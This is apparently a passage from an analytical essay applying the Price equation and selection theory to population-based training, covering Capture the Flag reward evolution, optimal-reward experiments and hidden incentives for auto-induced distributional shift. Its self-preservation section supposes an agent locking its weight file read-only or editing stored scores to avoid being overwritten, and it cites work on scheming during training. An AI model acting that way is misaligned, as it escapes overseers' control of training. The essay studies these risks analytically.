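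$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i \delta_i).$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. It equals the average of the products $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the two averages. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes it as the change that comes from shifting frequencies while the values stay constant.

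The remaining part, $\operatorname{E}(w_i \delta_i)$, is the transmission term, which covers every other process (Frank, 2012, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*). In animals that includes mutation, and in PBT it is mainly the gradient learning between copying steps.

The transmission term weights each member by the number of copies it leaves. A parent that reproduces little contributes little to it (Frank, 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*). A PBT member that a worker overwrites contributes nothing, so whatever it was about to learn has no effect on the population.

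In biology, selection often improves a trait while errors in transmission degrade it. In PBT, gradient learning usually improves the score, so both selection and learning can make members better at the task. Frank's 2025 paper treats gradient descent and natural selection as special cases of a single law.

### A population of ten

For example, ten members might play a game in which collecting items earns points and standing idle wastes time. The workers copy each of the top two members once, overwriting the bottom two.

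| Members | Copies left by each | Share of effort spent collecting | Share of time spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.0 and 0.1 |
| Middle six | 1 | 0.4 on average | 0.2 on average |
| Bottom two | 0 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Population average before copying | | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Population average after copying | | 0.52 | 0.14 |

For collecting, the average of $w_i z_i$ is $(2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6 + 6 \times 0.4)/10 = 0.52$. Subtracting $1 \times 0.42$ gives a covariance of 0.10, which equals the rise in the average. The transmission term is zero because no training has happened yet. Under this copying rule, the covariance can also be found by subtracting the bottom two agents' trait total from the top two's and dividing by ten.

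Idleness lowers the score, so it is more common among low-scoring members. Its covariance is −0.08, and its average falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Turning left at the start has no effect on the score. Its covariance is zero on average, but in any one round it may be positive or negative, depending on which members happen to have the habit.

Now suppose that training resumes and raises collecting by 0.1 in every copy of the top two, but doesn't change it in the other members. The average rises to 0.56. The covariance accounts for 0.10 of the total change of 0.14, and the transmission term accounts for 0.04.

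Okasha and Otsuka show that these figures do not, in general, measure the separate contributions of selection and learning. They measure each process's contribution by comparing the actual result with what would have happened without that process. With training but no copying, the average would have reached only 0.44, so copying made a difference of 0.12. With copying but no training, it would have reached 0.52, so training made a difference of 0.04. These differences add up to 0.16, which is more than the actual change, because the two extra copies were produced by copying and then learned, so their learning counts toward both differences. The contributions add up to the actual change only if the number of copies is uncorrelated with later learning. In PBT the two are probably correlated, since a good learning rate can raise both the present score and future progress.

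The calculation without copying also depends on how the overwritten members would have kept learning. Biologists cannot observe the equivalent for animals that leave no offspring, and Price set the value to zero. In PBT, a researcher who saved the members' weights can find out by restoring them and continuing the training.

To isolate the effect of selection, Okasha and Otsuka assume that the number of offspring an organism has does not affect what it passes on. They consider this perfectly realistic in biology, but it is false in PBT because a worker perturbs the hyperparameters of every new copy, which changes how that copy learns. Selection in PBT is therefore best measured across the copying step alone, as in the table.

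### Luck

The Price equation is true by definition, whatever caused the change. A positive covariance therefore doesn't prove that a trait helped its bearers.

Suppose ten members have identical skill, their scores differ only by luck, and the trait $z_i$ is the recorded score. The workers copy the two luckiest members over the two unluckiest, so the covariance is positive. When the workers next measure the population, the copies score no better on average than the other members, so the transmission term is negative and cancels the gain.

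A version of the equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accounts for luck by splitting the number of offspring into an expected number and a deviation from it. For a PBT member, the expected number is the average number of copies it would leave if the workers repeated the scoring many times. Influence concerns this expected number, and the deviation is drift.

The researcher has some choice about what to count as luck. If the members play on random maps, the researcher can treat an easy map as luck or as a known advantage to include in the expected number. For deciding whether a member's behaviour made a difference, it makes sense to treat the map as luck, as long as the member did nothing to bring it about.

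### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Even when luck plays no part, a trait can be correlated with success without causing it. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

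His standard illustration is a toy that sorts marbles. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are. A filter with round holes lets only red marbles through, so there is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, since a round green marble would have gone through too.

PBT routinely spreads useless traits along with useful ones because a worker copies a whole set of weights at once. Suppose that the best player in a population also spins in a circle whenever the screen turns blue, which doesn't affect its score. Its copies spin too, and after a few rounds the entire population may do so. This is selection of spinning but not selection for it, because the player was copied only for its skill. A researcher could confirm this by training the spinning away, leaving the skill intact, and checking that the score stays the same.

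Hyperparameters can also spread because of the weights they are paired with. A mediocre learning rate will spread if it belongs to a member with excellent weights. Jaderberg and colleagues separated the two in another of their DeepMind Lab experiments, where workers copied only hyperparameters, so a member's successful weights did not spread with its settings. Copying both weights and hyperparameters still gave the best results.

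Premise 4 of the argument in the previous section was that selection cannot favour a trait that does not affect selection. This is practically true by definition of selection for a trait. But a tendency to hoard could still spread without earning a point, as the spinning did. In a single run, this may be coincidence. For it to happen in run after run, something would have to connect hoarding with skill, such as dependence on the same weights. Biologists call a similar effect pleiotropy, where one gene influences several traits.

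Sober's distinction has critics. *The natures of selection* argues that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population should count as contributors to fitness, so any account of selection is partly arbitrary. PBT narrows the problem, since everything that contributes to copying has to show up in one recorded number or in the rule that uses it, but a researcher still has to decide how to divide a network's behaviour into traits.

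Sober insists that claims about selection for a trait must specify the environment. Being big may be fitter than being small in a habitat with certain predators, but it is not fitter in general. Likewise, a claim about whether PBT selects for acquisitiveness must specify the task, the score and the copying rule.

### Influence without intention

A bright flower with plenty of nectar attracts more bees than a dull one, and the bees carry more of its pollen to other flowers. If it had been duller, it would have left fewer descendants. By the causal definition, the flower influences its own selection, even though it has no nervous system or aims.

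A network that collects items influences its selection in the same sense, even if nothing in it represents copying, workers or rivals. An agent that understood the copying rule could work out which behaviours would win it more copies, while other agents acquire such behaviours only through training and selection. This difference affects what an agent will do in new situations, but a behaviour that raises the score has the same effect on copying whether or not the agent intended it.

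Whatever does the selecting does not need an intention either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that there can be selection for a trait only if an agent consciously chooses it or if there are laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replies that selection for a trait is simply a matter of cause and effect. Biologists can show by experiment that insecticide selected for resistance in farm pests, although no farmer wanted resistant pests.

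### Three routes of influence

Whether members have influence is therefore a less useful question than how they have it. The process that leads from behaviour to copies can be written as

$$w_i = C(s_1, \ldots, s_N), \qquad s_i = S(b_i, e_i).$$

Member $i$ has behaviour $b_i$ under conditions $e_i$, which include the environment and any opponents. The scoring procedure $S$ turns this into a score $s_i$, and the copying rule $C$ turns the scores of all $N$ members into numbers of copies. Behaviour can affect the process at different points, as in this example of an apple-collecting game.

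| Route | What the behaviour changes | Example | Open to the Atari networks of 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the score | The member's performance on the task as set | The member finds apples faster | Yes |
| Through the conditions | The environment or the rivals at a later scoring | The member plants seeds that grow into trees before it is next scored | No, because each game started afresh and the networks did not meet |
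| Through the rule | The scoring procedure or the copying rule | The member edits the file in which the workers store the scores | No, because a network could only move a joystick |

A member can influence its selection by changing the conditions that it and its rivals face only if its actions have lasting effects, for example on a persistent world or on rivals that learn from what it does to them. Experiments on hidden incentives test for this kind of influence. The effects must also be unequal. If a member plants apple trees that feed the whole population equally well, every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and the member is copied no more often. It gains from planting only if its lineage gets more of the apples than its rivals do. When selection depends on rank, it could gain just as much by cutting down trees that only its rivals depend on.

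An agent can influence its selection through the rule only if it has access to the training system. PBT workers exchange scores through shared storage, so an agent with a command line and overly broad permissions could in principle change those scores. Self-modifying agents may have even more opportunities of this kind.

Some cases are harder to classify. A network may find a bug in a game that lets it collect the same apple forever. The designer did not intend this, but the scoring procedure has not changed and the network scores very well under it, so the network influences its selection through the score. The same is true of a member that fools a human judge into giving it high marks, provided the judge keeps applying the same standards. If the member persuades the judge to adopt new standards, it has changed the scoring procedure and so influences its selection through the rule.

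In reinforcement learning, a network's behaviour also determines what it learns from. A network that explores a distant part of a maze gets training data that one staying near the start does not. Exploring may lower its score at first but raise it later. In the Price equation, the effect of exploring appears first in the transmission term, as learning, and then in the covariance term at a later copying step, if the network keeps its slot until then. This still counts as influence through the score, because the network has changed only its own ability at the task.

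### Breeders and wild animals

By the causal definition, a breeder's animals influence their own selection. A dog that isn't bred because it bites might have had several litters if it had been gentle. A spaniel's floppy ears also influence whether it is bred, without any planning by the spaniel or its genes.

A breeder's judgement serves as the score, and animals influence their selection mostly by affecting that judgement. They can also influence selection through the conditions. A breeder who keeps hens in a shared pen and picks the best layers may end up picking bullies, which lay well because they keep the other hens away from the feed. Housing the hens separately would prevent this kind of influence, much as the separate games did for the Atari networks.

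Wild and farm animals differ in which behaviours influence their selection, and in who can change that. A talent for getting food helps a wild animal reproduce in almost any habitat. A farm animal gets its food and mates from the breeder, so greed helps it reproduce only if the breeder selects for greed or for a trait that goes with it. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that man "selects only for his own good" and can act only on traits he can see.

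The designer of a PBT run can also choose which behaviours to reward. If collecting items lost points in the ten-member game, and this reversed the ranking, copies of the members at 0.1 and 0.3 would replace those at 0.8 and 0.6. The average would fall from 0.42 to 0.32. In nature, by contrast, there is probably no habitat where a vixen would raise more cubs by catching fewer voles.

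## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in a population of copies

A fox that stays alive keeps her body, her genes and her chance of having more cubs. In a PBT run, the equivalents of these can be lost separately. At least four things could be the "self" that a member preserves, and each ends in a different way.

| Possible self | What ends it | What a network playing Atari can do to prolong it |
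|---|---|---|
| The character on the screen | Death in the game, or the end of the episode | Avoid danger |
| The present weights | The next gradient step, or overwriting | Score well, which delays overwriting only |
| The lineage | Overwriting of its last member | Score well |
| The slot | The end of the run | Nothing |

Suppose one lineage holds two of ten slots, and its members rank first and last. The worker training the last-ranked member overwrites that member's weights with a copy of the top-ranked member's. One set of weights is gone, but no character has died in any game, the slot is still filled, and the lineage still has two members.

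Every gradient step changes a network's weights, so preserving the present weights would be an odd goal. If a network could block those changes, it would stop learning, fall behind and lose its slot. It makes more sense to ask whether a network could protect itself from being overwritten while it keeps learning.

Once the descendants of one initial member fill every slot in the population, as happened in the 2017 Atari experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, no copying step can end that lineage, whatever its members do. Selection can then only favour some of its branches over others.

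### Staying alive in the game

Selection favours keeping the character alive when death costs points. Take a game in which the character collects $a$ apples per step on average and dies with probability $d$ at the end of each step, and an episode lasts at most $T$ steps. The expected score is

$$a \cdot \frac{1-(1-d)^T}{d},$$

where the fraction is the expected number of steps that the character plays. With 0.1 apples per step, a 1% risk of death and a limit of 1,000 steps, the character lasts about 100 steps and collects 10 apples. Halving the risk raises the total to about 20, which is as much as collecting twice as fast would achieve. Workers would copy a network that dodged better, and careful play would spread.

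Caution stops helping at some point. A network that halves its risk by hiding, but therefore collects only 0.04 apples per step, averages 8 apples and loses to the reckless network.

The designer can also reverse the preference. If the game takes away a point for every step, and the character can die and end the episode by jumping into a pit, the network that makes it jump at once scores best and keeps its slot. PBT would spread jumping as readily as it spread dodging.

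### Protection from overwriting

A network playing Atari cannot observe the copying and can affect it only through its score, so two ways of playing that produce the same distribution of scores carry the same risk that its weights will be overwritten.

Even then, selection does not reward self-protection in itself. In the ten-member population, where the top two replace the bottom two, a middling member that plays erratically might finish in the top two in a fifth of rounds and in the bottom two in another fifth. If it plays steadily, it always finishes in the middle, so its weights are never overwritten. But both styles leave one copy on average after a round (for erratic play, $0.2 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1$), so selection favours neither.

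Showing the network its rank would give it slightly more information to act on. In last place it could take risks, since a lower score couldn't worsen its rank, and near the top it could take risks or play safe depending on the gap in scores. It would still influence its selection only through its score.

Suppose one of the ten members has a trait that stops its worker from overwriting it. Its copies inherit the trait, which has no effect on play. When the protected member finishes in the bottom two, it keeps its slot, and only the other low-scoring slot receives a copy.

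If the protected member always scores badly, it keeps its slot for the whole run but never spreads, because workers copy only the top two. In the Price equation, the covariance between protection and number of copies is then zero. The covariance would be −0.1 for a trait found only in one unprotected member at the bottom.

Once the protected member reaches the top two, whether through learning or luck, it has two copies, both protected. No worker can remove either of them, so the number of protected members can rise but never fall.

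If all ten members are equally skilled and chance decides the ranking, an ordinary member leaves one copy per round on average. The protected member leaves 1.2, because it has the same chance of gaining a slot and no chance of losing one. An ordinary member's descendants eventually fill the population one time in ten, while the protected member's always do, after about 25 rounds on average. The trait never raises its bearer's score, but there is selection for it in Sober's sense, because it causes its bearers to leave more copies.

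Low skill slows the spread of a protected lineage but doesn't reverse it. A protected member that reaches the top two only once in fifty rounds waits about fifty rounds for its second slot, and its lineage then keeps both. If both members usually finish in the bottom two, where workers normally replace members, copying almost stops. When all ten members are protected, copying stops completely and each member learns separately.

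Whether PBT selects for self-preservation thus depends on what its members can access. An Atari network can only move a joystick, which cannot stop its weights from being overwritten. A language-model agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its weights might prevent this by making the file read-only. The agent would not need to want to survive, because a habit of locking files learned for some harmless reason would spread in the same way if copies inherited it.

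### Two kinds of resource

Resource-seeking is similarly ambiguous. It can mean seeking task resources, such as apples, points and territory, which are valuable inside the training environment, or training resources, such as compute and slots, which are valuable to the training process.

In plain PBT, a member can collect resources within its task, and if the score counts those resources, its lineage gains slots in the population. But the member doesn't collect slots itself or choose how much compute it gets. Task resources and compute overlap in some other systems, such as Avida, where small self-copying programs get processor time based on what they do.

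The ancestors of a PBT population that gathers apples therefore also gained compute, so an appetite for apples can look like a disguised appetite for compute. The best evidence on whether it is one comes from experiments in which selection shaped what the agents found rewarding.

### Capture the Flag

In the best-known of these experiments, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. The team said this was the first time an agent had reached human level in a popular 3D multiplayer first-person game. *Science* published the work in 2019.

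In Capture the Flag, two teams spend five minutes trying to steal each other's flags. A player scores by touching the opposing team's flag and carrying it home while their own flag is safe at their base. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay, but the game continues. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps, for about 450,000 games each.

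The goal was for the team to win, but a single win or loss after 4,500 actions gives an agent very little to learn from. An agent trained by self-play with only that reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore divided the problem into two loops.

In the inner loop, an agent learned by gradient steps from its own internal reward. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and agent $p$ had a table $w_p$ that turned each event $\rho$ into a reward. In the outer loop, PBT changed these tables and the hyperparameters, and selected agents for winning. In simplified form, the two quantities to maximise were

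$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins}),$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less.

The training program periodically compared each agent with another sampled agent. It used their Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, to estimate how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat a team of two copies of the other. If the estimate fell below a threshold (70% in the preprint), the losing agent received the better agent's policy, reward table and hyperparameters. Each inherited reward value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.

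After such a change, an agent played 1,000 games before the program could change it again. Since these changes followed copying, the pause seems to have temporarily protected new copies from being overwritten. Every new copy got the same protection, so no inherited trait could spread by providing it.

### How the rewards changed

Early in training, the agents' reward tables put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled in relative size. The agents often followed their teammates midway through training, but by the end they had mostly stopped and spent more time defending their base.

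So although the agents were selected for winning, their reward for touching a flag, the most obvious resource in the task, became weaker as they became better players. A strong reward may help a beginner learn where the flags are, but a skilled team also has to stop its opponents.

The designers also did much to shape these appetites, because they set the sign of all 13 starting values. For example, capturing, picking up or returning a flag had a positive value, as did a teammate's success. Getting tagged had a negative value, whether or not the agent was carrying a flag. A 20% change cannot alter a value's sign, so PBT could strengthen or weaken an appetite but could not create or reverse one.

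The penalty for getting tagged is the closest thing to self-preservation in the table. Quake's default scoring has no such penalty, so it came from the designers' choice of signs. Jaderberg and colleagues plot how three of the 13 values changed, but not this one, so we can't tell from the results whether selection strengthened it. Selection could have strengthened or weakened it, because avoiding tags keeps an agent in play, but an agent that draws two opponents away and gets tagged may let its teammate score.

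### What the evolved rewards added

To see what each part of the method contributed, the team compared the full agents with simpler versions. One comparison used a variant called fetch, in which two copies of the same agent collect flags without opponents. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

| Players | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots that came with the game | 14 |
| Self-play with Quake's default points as rewards | 9 |
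| PBT with Quake's default points as rewards | 14 |
| PBT with evolved rewards | 23 |
| PBT with evolved rewards and a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 is due to the evolved rewards, since nothing else differed between those two versions. Fetch measures navigation and teamwork rather than winning, but the ratings from Capture the Flag itself are consistent with this result. The best agent that learned from Quake's default points levelled off below strong human players, while the full agents were rated well above them.

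Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in tournaments with the agents. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time.

The agents did have some physical advantages. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. With their accuracy lowered to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

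Two professional games testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one complex map after six hours, by drawing out the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. On new maps, the same pair won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice.

### Appetites for things that earn nothing

In Capture the Flag, selection for winning shaped the agents' rewards for other things. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already explained why this can help, using much simpler agents, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They distinguish fitness, the designer's measure of success, from the reward function the agent learns from. The agent tries to get reward, and the designer searches for the reward function that leads to the most fitness.

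Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the optimal reward function for an agent $A$ as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle}\,\{F(h)\}.$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is everything that happens while the agent lives and learns there with reward function $r_A$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that whole life. The formula does not specify how to search for good reward functions. In these experiments, a computer tried thousands of them without copying any agents, but a PBT outer loop that also tunes rewards is another way to search.

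In their clearest experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and eating satisfies it for a single step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and the best one was this:

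| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry most of the time, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst, even though the search evaluated them only on food.

Fitness depended closely on the amount of desire, peaking at a penalty of 0.04 and falling when the penalty was higher or lower. Some reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents drank far more and ate too little.

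In another experiment, food was hidden in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still encouraged the agent to open them, because it penalized being hungry with a half-open box less than most other hungry states. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes for half their lives without gaining any fitness, but were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for food first had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

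The largest effect came from an experiment in which an agent looks for worms in a small maze with three corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, which the agent cannot see until it gets there. After the agent eats it, another worm appears in a different corridor.

| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 60.5 |
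| Small reward for eating, large reward for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal was eating did worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model that ignored the agent's history, so it predicted food where it had found food before and got stuck. A strong drive to seek novelty kept the agent moving.

### Why limited agents need intermediate goals

In each case, the extra reward made up for something the agent lacked. Singh and colleagues consider this a major function of such rewards in general. An agent with unlimited time and a good enough learning method could start with a reward for food alone and learn that it needs water, but a short-lived agent does better with thirst built in.

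The same paper quotes Samuelson and Swinkels on the evolution of human preferences. They argue that someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do best by valuing only the expected number of their descendants. In their view, wanting food and sex is valuable because people lack that understanding.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the point to agent design in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that well-chosen internal goals that differ from the designer's can improve an agent's performance. Such goals can also be produced without a population. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), gradient steps improve a single agent's reward function during its lifetime.

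Even if the designer's metric alone determines selection, PBT can produce agents that pursue things the metric ignores. A metric that gives no points for water, territory or safety can still favour agents that desire them, if these things help a limited agent score. However, all the goods in these experiments were task resources.

### From flags to compute

None of these experiments could have produced a reward for compute, because the search on the six-by-six grid considered only hunger and thirst, and the Capture the Flag reward tables had entries only for 13 game events. A neural network might represent something that its reward table leaves out. But an agent's actions in a game could get it more compute only by improving its results, so neither gradient steps nor copying could favour wanting compute for its own sake.

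The resource-seeking that did appear also looks too specific to be a general drive to acquire resources. In the food-and-water experiment, only a narrow range of thirst penalties did better than the best rewards that ignored thirst. In Capture the Flag, the reward for picking up flags shrank when other things became more important for winning.

The possibility of transfer is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. The first is that a reward function found by such a search captures whatever stays the same across the training environments. The need for water was constant, but food and water changed corners from one life to the next, so the reward function did not depend on location. If a designer trained a population on hundreds of games with different valuable items, gathering useful things early might help in all of them, and selection could then favour gathering in general. The novelty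 reward in the worm experiment was already fairly general, since it was not defined in terms of worms.

The second reason is that an agent can come to want something new by learning that it helps the agent get what it already wants. People learn to want money because it buys things they already want, though it is far too recent for evolution to have given them a specific appetite for it. Similarly, an agent that understood that more compute would help it win more flags might seek compute without any inherited desire for it. It would also need an opportunity to get compute, which the Capture the Flag agents did not have.

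Some abilities carried over from Capture the Flag to fetch, a similar task. Agents trained only on Capture the Flag collected 37 flags per match in fetch, compared with 44 for agents of the same design trained on fetch itself. But both tasks use flags, which the agents had already learned to carry home, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with a resource they had never seen.

A direct test would compare two groups of populations, one scored on gathering items and the other on an equally difficult task that involves no gathering, such as finding the way out of a maze. Researchers would then freeze the weights to prevent further learning and put the agents in a new environment that offers compute, perhaps as extra planning time before each move. The new resource should look nothing like the old items, because otherwise the agents might respond to it as if it were one of them.

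If extra planning time raises the score, an agent may take it only because it understands the task. A more revealing test would make the extra time useless or have it slightly lower the score. If the gatherers still took more of it than the maze-solvers, their resource-seeking would have spread beyond the task resources that selection favoured.

Even that would not show that a network seeks more slots in the population. Extra planning time helps a network during an episode, whereas an extra slot means another copy of it. To test whether agents seek more copies, researchers could offer a choice that leads to more copies but brings no benefit in the game. The agents would need some way to get information about the choice's effect, which no Atari network has.

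Researchers would also have to test whether copying caused the agents to seek compute. They could train the same networks by gradient steps alone, and if those networks took just as much compute, PBT would not be needed to explain the behavior. They would also need many separate PBT runs, because the members of one population often descend from a single founder, so thirty compute-seeking agents from one run may count as only one independent case.

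## Changing the conditions under which one is scored

The Atari networks began every game afresh, so nothing a network did in one game could make its next game easier. In many real tasks, earlier actions affect later conditions. For example, a program that recommends news articles affects what its readers will want tomorrow and which of them come back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave PBT populations tasks of this kind and found that copying often favoured members that gave up some performance now for better conditions later, even when the gradient steps ignored the future.

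### Auto-induced distributional shift

Machine learning usually assumes that a system's inputs don't depend on its earlier outputs. When a system's own behaviour changes its inputs, Krueger and colleagues call the change auto-induced distributional shift. For example, if a program that predicts car crashes warns drivers and they brake in time, there are fewer crashes left to predict. If the program learned from summer data, it will also meet snowy roads in winter, but that shift is not auto-induced, because winter comes whatever the program predicts.

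Everyone wanted fewer crashes, but other shifts are less welcome. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. No one can tell from the metric alone which of these happened.

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims about an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
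- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. An incentive for the recommender to drive readers away is present if some readers are easier to predict than others. It may stay hidden under gradient steps that respond only to the error on the current click, but a copying rule that compares recommenders after their readerships have changed may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles put people off.

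Researchers can only observe whether a learner pursues an incentive, and a weak learner may fail to pursue one that is revealed to it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tasks simple enough that a learner could be expected to pursue any revealed incentive. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. A learner passes if it ignores the future benefit.

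### The prediction test

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step, with no input to go on. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both. However, the spread of $y_1$ depends on a hidden state $s$, which the learner's previous prediction determined:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s_t\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat y_2 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

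If the learner predicts slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$, its expected squared error on that number rises by about $0.5^2 = 0.25$. At the next step $y_1$ is certain to be zero, which lowers its expected error by $\sigma^2$. Doing this at every step therefore reduces the learner's total expected error whenever $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. But each gradient step uses only the current error, so it pulls the prediction for $y_2$ back towards zero.

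### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, a single player plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
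| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it also puts the learner in the top row at the next step, where every reward is lower by 1. Each defection therefore reduces the learner's total reward by 1/2. A learner that defects with probability $p$ earns $-p/2$ per step on average, ranging from 0 for constant cooperation to −1/2 for constant defection.

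The learner observes nothing, not even its last move, and its policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. They set the discount factor to zero, so only the reward at the same step counted. This is called myopic training, and it should teach the learner to defect. Defecting is the desired result in this test because it means the learner ignores its effect on the future.

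### What copying changed

Learners trained by gradient steps alone passed both tests almost every time. When Krueger and colleagues added PBT, with the usual 20% cut-off, the members often failed, even though the rewards and the discount factor were unchanged. Each member's score was its reward (or negative loss) at the last step before copying.

Failures were more common when the population was large (up to 1,000 members) and when the interval between copying steps, measured in training steps, was short. Krueger and colleagues expected both effects. A large population is more likely to contain a few members that do exceptionally well by investing in the future, and copying then spreads them. Short intervals give members more chances to copy.

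The Price equation helps to explain why the interval matters. Members that cooperate more tend to score higher in the game, so the covariance between cooperation and number of copies is positive. The transmission term is negative because the gradient steps move every member towards defection. Selection acts after each of these small changes if the interval is one step, but if the interval is long, all the members may have learned to defect before the first comparison, leaving very little variation for selection to act on.

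The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses these results in a report on whether AI systems might scheme during training. In the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, he warns that what designers call an episode may be shorter than the period over which training rewards a model for planning. In his example, 1,000 StarCraft agents each play 100 games, learning as they go, and the designer then keeps the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could lose early games in a way that improved its last one, training would select for this at least somewhat, even though each game is called a separate episode. Carlsmith adds that this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient steps. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the two pressures opposed each other, and which prevailed depended on the size of the population and the interval.

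### Failure at an interval of one step

Members learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single step. The workers then compared them on the reward from one move, where defecting always earns more. This counts against the natural explanation that copying responds to a longer stretch of time than the gradient steps do.

The reward from one move also depends on the member's previous move. Suppose one member defects 10% of the time and another 90%. When a worker evaluates a single move, the first member has probably just cooperated, and its expected reward is −0.05. The second has probably just defected, and its expected reward is −0.45. The gradient steps favour the better action in the member's current state, but the copying rule compares members by rewards that also depend on the states their previous moves put them in.

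Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five members that learn nothing between copying steps. All five cooperate until member A1 switches to defecting. The workers then replace the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest scorer after every step. Krueger and colleagues follow the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. Their reward table implies that defection instead disappears:

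| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 over A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 over A1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A2 |
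| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No change in behaviour |

Defecting gives a high score once in each slot, when it follows a cooperative move. After that, the slot's occupant scores −1/2 and drops to the bottom. The damage stays with the slot when the occupant is replaced, so at steps 4 and 6 a newly copied cooperator scores −1 because the previous occupant defected. In the actual experiments, gradient steps would keep bringing defection back, and copying would have to keep removing it.

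### Two controls

PBT could therefore favour cooperation either by optimising over a longer period or by picking up the correlation between a member's habits and its current state. Krueger and colleagues tested each possibility with an algorithm that shared only that feature with PBT.

For the longer period, a second REINFORCE algorithm replaced PBT and adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. Optimizing reward over a long enough interval is therefore sufficient to produce cooperation, even without a population.

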